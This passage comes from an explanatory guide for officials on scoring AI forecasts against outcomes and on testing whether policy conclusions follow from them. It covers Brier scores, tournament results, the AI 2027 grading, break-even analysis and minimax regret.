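If there was little or no difference, the channel might be useful in both crises. Players might also have arrived already wanting better relations with China, which their predictions before play would show. Or the trial might be too small. If the rogue AI raises the chance that a group recommends the channel from 30 to 80 percent, eight sessions would produce a complete split only about 10 percent of the time. With 20 sessions under each premise, the expected result would be 16 to 6, a difference that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time. That would take 40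 two-hour sessions, fewer than the 52 that RAND ran in about a year.

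## How to check forecasts against what happened

Once a forecast's date has passed, an auditor can compare the forecast with what happened. The comparison requires a score, because a forecaster who gave an event a 30 percent chance was not simply right or wrong when it happened.

### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

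Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.5², which is the 0.25 mentioned earlier.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

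| Group | Probability | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3 percent | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 8.6 percent | 0.835 | 0.007 |

Both groups did very badly on this question, though the experts did somewhat better because they gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it a 0.01 percent chance scores 0.9998, although the first thought it 100 times as likely. The logarithmic score separates them better. When the event happens, this score is −ln(f), where f is the forecast probability, so the two forecasters score 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecaster who answered zero gets an infinite penalty. An auditor checking warnings of rare catastrophes should therefore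 calculate both scores.

Calibration takes many forecasts to measure. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts using only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 | 5 | 10 percent |
| 40 percent | 30 | 18 | 60 percent |
| 80 percent | 20 | 14 | 70 percent |

This forecaster is well calibrated at 10 percent, too low at 40 and too high at 80. To get the calibration error, the auditor squares each gap and averages the results, weighted by the number of forecasts: (50 × 0² + 30 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.1²) / 100, or 0.014. The average Brier score is 0.173, and the remaining 0.159 comes from variation in outcomes within each row, such as the 14 events that happened and the six that didn't among those given 80 percent.

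Good calibration alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Of the 100 events, 37 happened, so someone who answered 37 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated. But those forecasts wouldn't have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, and their Brier score would have been worse, at 0.233.

### The tournament's first 38 results

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, scores forecasts from the tournament, whose 169 participants answered 172 questions. It covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which concerned AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

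Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
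| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. But everything in the table happened, so the comparison favours whoever gave higher probabilities, and someone who answered 100 percent to every question about technology would have scored a perfect zero.

Expecting rapid progress made forecasts less accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on AI, but there it made their forecasts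 more accurate.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

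An official therefore has little reason to prefer either group for short-range forecasts in general, but more reason to doubt the superforecasters on AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues describe a separate contest, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. The two contests are not fully independent evidence, because both included the MATH benchmark and covered the same surge in language models.

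The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate people had been consistently more worried about extinction, or less, that would have been useful evidence in the dispute between the two groups.

Accuracy and views on risk could still be related, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, but only a tenth of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill rather than luck. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. A study of 169 people would miss a correlation that small more often than not.

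### LEAP's coding forecast

LEAP's panelists answered their fourth survey between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, about five years earlier than forecast.

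*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. That conclusion is fair for the question the institute asked, which will resolve at 33 percent or higher regardless of how later models perform.

The result is a much less precise measure of ability. A reader pointed out below the article that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. If we treat the 15 as a random sample of such problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be from 15 to 58 percent. A forecast of the best score is also partly a forecast of luck, because many models take the test and only the top result counts.

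In the April and May 2026 survey, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. This is consistent with their earlier forecasts having been too cautious, but it is a change of opinion that nobody can score until 2040.

### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

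*AI 2027* assigns no probability to its story as a whole, so the story can't be given a Brier score. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The AI Futures Project instead measured how fast the world was moving compared with the story. In its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a multiplier of 1 means a quantity is growing at the predicted pace, and 0.5 means half as fast.

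Suppose a scenario predicts that a quantity will rise from 100 to 400 in a year, and it rises to 200. That is a third of the predicted progress when measured in units (100 out of 300), but half when measured in doublings (one out of two). An auditor who sees progress reported as a multiplier of the predicted pace should therefore check which scale the grader used.

The project's headline estimate is that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The graders combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The graders prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. That reason is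 sensible, but weights chosen before anyone knew the results would be more convincing.

The choice changes the dates by months. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The next table counts from the scenario's publication in April 2025 and assumes each pace continues.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
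| 84 percent | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75 percent | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65 percent | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moves the 65 percent dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual predictions varied in accuracy far more than the average suggests. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

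The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction the auditor uses. METR's 80 percent horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the project had published, which contained an error. An auditor judging what officials were told should use 0.66, because most readers had seen only the faulty curve, though 1.04 is better for judging the model.

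The scenario did worst on how much AI speeds up software research, mainly because the graders now think this "uplift" was lower to begin with. For example, a forecaster might believe that AI already makes research 1.1 times as fast and predict 1.3 by the end of the year, then decide that the true figures were 1.0 at the start and 1.1 at the end. There has then been no progress from the original starting point of 1.1, but half the predicted increase from the corrected one of 1.0. One of the graders acknowledged in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that he hadn't been sure how best to handle such revisions.

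He added that revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario since the grading and that company valuations were now about on track, so the same method would probably give those categories a higher grade today. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August update, uses estimates of uplift and revenue to work out how much computing and research progress full automation of coding will take, so an error in the uplift estimate can now distort the forecast as well as the grade.

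The AI Futures Project judged most of the story's descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these predictions are weaker evidence. The prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The passage on how companies train models to follow written principles was, by the project's own account, already true when the scenario came out. The story was clearly wrong about the race between companies, giving the leader an advantage of three to nine months when the graders put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. The project graded its own work, so an outsider should repeat the grading, and can do so using the public spreadsheet of predictions and results.

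### The 2025 public survey

The group's Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland also helped run a public forecasting survey with the website AI Digest. It had 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
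|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
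| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | 0.625 percent |

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project says the forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. "About right" is a little generous, because the median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld.

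The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 percent, while the survey was open. Someone who answered in January had to foresee a rise from 24 to 40 percent, which is much easier than foreseeing a rise from 2 to 40 percent. An auditor could score the early and late answers separately.

The revenue forecast started from too low a figure, because the $4.7 billion relied on a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue grew almost fivefold, which hardly anyone expected, so the old figure explains only a small part of the error.

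The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a person would get by answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to say much about anyone's skill.

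The respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate about 2025, but the difference was not significant. As in the tournament, people with very different long-term views were about equally accurate in the short term.

### Traps in scoring

Forecasters can score well on easy questions without much skill. In one Metaculus forecasting tournament for AI systems, 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Answering 20 percent to all of them would have earned an average Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent, without any knowledge of the subjects. An auditor should compare a forecaster with a simple rule on the same questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

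A scorer who picks the questions afterwards can make almost any forecaster look good or bad, even without meaning to, because some forecasts can be proved wrong earlier than others. If a forecast says a benchmark score will reach 14 percent by December, a score of 33 percent in January proves it too low, but no result in January can prove it too high. Early checks of AI forecasts, such as the LEAP result, will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often.

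In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra scored in August the predictions she had made in January for the whole year. Her forecast of time horizons had seemed too cautious by early March. She had also predicted that AI would fail to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She initially counted that prediction as wrong, but found the outcome ambiguous when she looked more closely.

Benchmarks and risk categories can change between the forecast and the result. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly replaces its problems. The RE-Bench result in the 2025 survey covers five of the seven original tasks, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its analysis. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so a fourth question about its ratings never resolved. The auditor should keep a dated copy of the question and the test, and score the forecast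 against that version where possible.

A forecast can change its own outcome by prompting people to act, so the scorer needs to check whether any condition attached to the forecast held.

Many of the most important forecasts can't be scored yet. One of the tournament's questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1 percent and experts 9 percent. Until then an auditor can at least test whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. If an event has a constant probability p of happening in each period, its probability of happening within n periods is:

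1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If someone gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance in the next five years and expects the risk to stay constant, they should give it a 41 percent chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). If they say 12 percent instead, they must believe the risk will almost vanish after the first five years, and the auditor can ask why.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

Old long-range forecasts are often impossible to score because they were worded too loosely, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders.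 The last forecasts came due in 2022.

| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than the other forecasters, but specialists in border conflicts were not. On both subjects, accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, and error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Even at 25 years, the forecasts of nuclear weapons were good. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, specialists given one country that became a nuclear power and one that didn't would have ranked the pair correctly about 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the other forecasters.

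This is limited evidence that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead. Only 13 forecasters, four of them specialists, took part in 1988, and 34 took part in 1997. All the successful nuclear forecasts concern three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on single events. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

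The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that are easier to forecast because they change slowly and have known warning signs, such as a weapons programme already under way. The follow-up concedes that most of the questions may have been easy compared with those in other tournaments. AI, by contrast, has been changing quickly, and there are no past arrivals of AGI from which to learn the warning signs. A reader commented on *How feasible is long-range forecasting* that predictability depends completely on the subject. For example, we can be almost certain that the Sun will exist in 10 years, but we have no idea how a coin tossed then will land.

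### What a short-range record implies about 2050

Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record on one-year questions about AI says there is a 45 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The record is good evidence that this person reads questions carefully, follows the field and isn't overconfident. An official can reasonably trust them more than others about next year's benchmarks, and give their view of 2050 some extra weight where it depends on the same trends.

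How much weight a forecaster's track record deserves depends on how much of the forecast it has tested. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that AI will keep improving at about its present rate, and a 50 percent chance that such improvement would produce AGI by 2050. We assume AGI can't arrive any other way. The forecaster's record on short-range questions helps us judge the first estimate but is almost no help with the second, because no question about AGI has ever resolved. If the true value of the second were 20 percent, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 18 percent, and if it were 80 percent, the overall chance would be 72 percent.

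Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over between subjects, even within a single year. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted benchmarks fairly well but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. A forecast of how AI will affect jobs or politics in 2050 has to get economic and social questions like these right. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* study of about one million resolved forecasts. Probabilities on four forecasting platforms generally matched how often events happened, but with systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas.

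The same caution applies to AI forecasters. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that the best AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Officials need conditional forecasts to compare policies, so they may not be able to judge how far to trust a system from its score on ordinary questions.

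A record of short-range forecasts is most useful when rival forecasters have agreed in advance on what would count against them. Suppose one expects AGI by 2040 and another doesn't expect it this century. The first gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to run a small company unaided for a year by 2030, under a precise test, and the second gives 20 percent. If it happens, an official should triple the credibility of the first view relative to the second, and if it doesn't, halve it. Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would give officials several such results before 2030. But questions on which both forecasters give the same probability can't help an official choose between them, however accurate the forecasts are.

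## How to test whether the policy conclusion follows

A forecast can be accurate and still not support the policy someone bases on it. Besides the forecast probability, an official needs to know what the options are, how much each would reduce the damage, what each would cost, and how much to value what is at stake. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

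### Break-even probability

The break-even probability is the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution / harm it would avert

Suppose a measure costs 1 billion euros and would avert 50 billion in damage if the harm occurred. It is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2 percent. If one panel estimates 1 percent, the expected saving is 0.5 billion, so the government should reject the measure. If another panel estimates 6 percent, the expected saving is 3 billion, so the government should adopt it. If the measure cost only 100 million, the break-even probability would be 0.2 percent, and the government should adopt it whichever panel was right.

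American regulators already use break-even analysis. The US Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to use it when they can't put a monetary value on important costs or benefits, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018).

The 50 billion in the example combines two premises: the size of the loss and the share of it that the measure would prevent. Suppose the full loss is 500 billion, so the measure prevents a tenth of it. Only that share changes in the next table.

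| Share of the loss prevented | Harm averted (billion euros) | Break-even probability | Panel answering 1 percent | Panel answering 6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 | 20 percent | Reject | Reject |
| 3 percent | 15 | 6.7 percent | Reject | Reject |
| 10 percent | 50 | 2 percent | Reject | Adopt |
| 25 percent | 125 | 0.8 percent | Adopt | Adopt |
| 50 percent | 250 | 0.4 percent | Adopt | Adopt |

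The panels' disagreement affects the decision only if the measure would prevent between 3.3 and 20 percent of the loss. If engineers' estimates of its effectiveness range from 1 to 50 percent, they differ 50-fold, compared with sixfold for the panels. A trial of the measure would then be more useful than a third panel.

A precaution can also make things worse. If strict rules drove developers to countries with weaker oversight and increased the expected loss, the rules would not be justified, however likely the harm. A higher forecast probability of harm would then strengthen the case against them.

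*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against the danger of biological catastrophes. The danger would cancel out the benefits if it killed an average of 0.16 percent of people a year. Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply 0.0021 percent for superforecasters and 0.0385 percent for experts. These figures differ 18-fold, but both are well below the threshold, so the disagreement doesn't change the conclusion that the benefits outweigh the danger. The same two forecasts could still lead to opposite conclusions about a particular laboratory safety rule, because the rule's own costs and benefits would set a different threshold.

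### Values and effectiveness in published estimates

How much risk is worth accepting can depend as much on values as on facts. In a set of slides, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of AI killing everyone would be worth accepting in exchange for much faster economic growth. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra consumption, the answer is 33 percent. With the same forecast, the answer falls to 2 percent or less if extra consumption matters less to people who are already well off. If AI would also halve death rates, the answer under this second assumption rises to about 25 percent.

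Some estimates of how much governments should spend depend heavily on how well the spending works. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, but only about 0.5 percent if the spending removed just a tenth of the risk.

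*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even under the low risk estimates it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But its comparison assumes that the spending removes the risk completely, which no government can buy. The 10 percent is therefore an estimate of what removing the risk would be worth, and is little help in deciding how much to spend on programmes that might not work.

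### Whether extinction forecasts are too unreliable to use

To use a break-even probability, an official has to judge whether the real probability is above or below it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can credibly make that judgment for human extinction from AI.

Their argument starts with the lack of a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these reveals much about whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent AI.

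A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large a catastrophic one would be. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance.

Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. The experts' median of 3 percent is above the 2 percent threshold in the break-even example, while the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is below it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation rather than quantitative models.

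They also argue that track records can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so exaggerates the smallest risks. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

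Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government owes people reasons before it restricts their freedom. A ban on openly released AI models, for example, would burden everyone who benefits from them, and a forecaster's hunch isn't a reason those people have to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones, especially when less is at stake. But they oppose restricting AI development, and think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

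### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The claim about track records is too strong. Much of the difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Calibration is even easier to check. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance, and those forecasts are right, there is only about a 5 percent chance that none of the events happens (0.99³⁰⁰). An auditor who sees no events can therefore suspect that the forecaster tends to exaggerate rare risks. But this check helps little with forecasts of extinction, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over.

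Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Governments also have to consider other dangers without a clear reference class, such as nuclear escalation. She cites Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent about two weeks before the invasion. This is good evidence that crowds can forecast wars, but weak evidence that they can forecast extinction, which lacks the many precedents that invasions have.

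Hickman's better argument is that numbers let people say in advance what would change their minds. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack cut off US power for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, or 10 times the sceptic's total. The mistake supports her case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

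Several readers of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. One added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises inferring "it will be fine" from "we can't know how dangerous this is". Its author gives AI a 33 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but says the inference would be a bad argument even if AI never did any harm.

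Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing against an expensive or coercive policy justified mainly by a headline probability. If experts' estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which the policy breaks even, the forecast can't show whether the policy is worthwhile, and the government needs other evidence. Their argument is much weaker against a cheap precaution that would be worthwhile on almost any credible estimate.

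Their argument also doesn't show that restrictions are wrong. A government that rejects a measure that would break even at a 2 percent risk is acting as if the risk were below 2 percent. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a prediction about something unprecedented, so it needs the same kind of support. And if governments owe people reasons for restricting AI, they arguably also owe them reasons for letting companies expose the public to its risks.

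The break-even calculation requires the probability of harm without the measure, but an extinction forecast may already assume that people will take precautions. If a panel answers 1 percent because it expects governments to act, an official can't use that 1 percent as a reason not to act. Similarly, people would probably try to deflect an approaching asteroid, which lowers the chance of an impact, but that lower chance is no reason to skip the deflection.

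### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence a forecaster has. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two more measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

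In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, since you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could all have stars. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, the share of the seen sides that have stars.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week discussion, worried participants and sceptics gave estimates that differed by a factor of up to 250. Lohn shows that both groups could still have the same Belief. In the next table, the probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it.

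| Group | Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05 percent | 49.95 percent | 50 percent | 50.05 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Worried participants | 0.05 percent | 0.15 percent | 99.8 percent | 99.85 percent | 25 percent |

Nobody asked the participants for these numbers. If the numbers were right, the groups would disagree only about the case against catastrophe, and an official should then pay for research on whether safeguards work rather than another study of how AI might cause harm. But Lohn thinks the two groups' arguments suggest they also differed in Belief.

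Officials can get the missing information by also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They should be careful about combining the answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one common rule gives about 4 percent. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results. Officials also can't multiply Belief by a loss to get an expected saving, so they need another way to choose a policy.

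### Robust decision making and regret

Robust decision making is a way to compare policies when people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts calculate how each policy would perform in many futures, look for the conditions in which the leading policy fails, revise the policy to cope with them, and test it again. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends the method for AI. It argues that current approaches lead to gridlock when people can't agree on assumptions, and to overconfidence when they do agree and the future turns out differently.

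One rule for choosing among the policies is minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any available policy could have achieved in that future. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret across all the futures considered is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy, testing candidate policies across 100 models with different structures.

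In this invented example, a government can wait, prepare by building capacity for testing and emergency response, or restrict AI development. Each cell shows the total loss in billions of euros, including the cost of the policy, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI progress slows | Fast progress, minor accidents | Fast progress, catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (4) | 100 (80) | 80 |
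| Prepare | 5 (5) | 6 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |
| Restrict | 30 (30) | 35 (29) | 20 (0) | 30 |

Minimax regret favours preparing. A government that looked only at the worst loss would restrict AI, because its worst loss would then be 35 billion rather than 40 billion, even though restriction does far worse than preparation in two of the three scenarios. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) notes that choosing by the worst outcome is often too conservative.

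An auditor can also work out which probabilities would support the choice. If the two milder scenarios are equally likely, preparing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of catastrophe is between about 0.8 and 57 percent. Panels that estimate this chance at 1 and 6 percent would therefore both recommend preparing. They disagreed in the break-even example partly because the only alternative to the measure was doing nothing.

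Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but it depends heavily on which scenarios and policies the analyst includes. Without the catastrophe column, waiting has the smallest maximum regret, at 4 billion. Adding a policy can also change the result, even if nobody would choose that policy. Suppose the analyst adds a total ban on AI, with losses of 90, 90 and 5 billion. The smallest loss in a catastrophe is now 5 billion, so preparing has a maximum regret of 35 billion. Restricting AI still has a maximum regret of 30 billion and becomes the recommended policy. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with each scenario and policy removed in turn.

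### Triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as planning scenarios and separating policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems are useful on any timeline. The case for strict safety rules in the near term depends on powerful AI arriving soon, while the case for waiting to see how AI affects jobs depends on having time to respond.

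For policies that depend on timing, they suggest observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. The evidence required should depend on the policy. A government may need to act on a dangerous capability as soon as a company demonstrates it, but can wait for actual job losses before launching retraining programmes, provided that it has prepared them in advance.

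Sarma and colleagues also warn against triggers that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and difficult benchmarks, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The warning is fair, but a trigger that only prompts a discussion is easy to ignore. A department can reduce that risk by naming in advance who will measure the indicator, who must reconsider the policy, and by what date.

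A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a department wants safeguards in place when the time horizon reaches a work-month, or 167 hours. The safeguards take 18 months to build, and the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon would double 4.5 times during construction, so the department must start building when the horizon reaches 167 / 2^4.5, or about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level by February 2026. If the trigger were set at 167 hours, the safeguards would be ready 18 months too late, and checking the horizon only once a year could add almost 12 months to the delay.

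### Planning for capabilities

Another approach is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the UK's experience of COVID-19 to illustrate the danger of planning for a single threat. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate people without symptoms spreading the disease.

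Their method has four steps:

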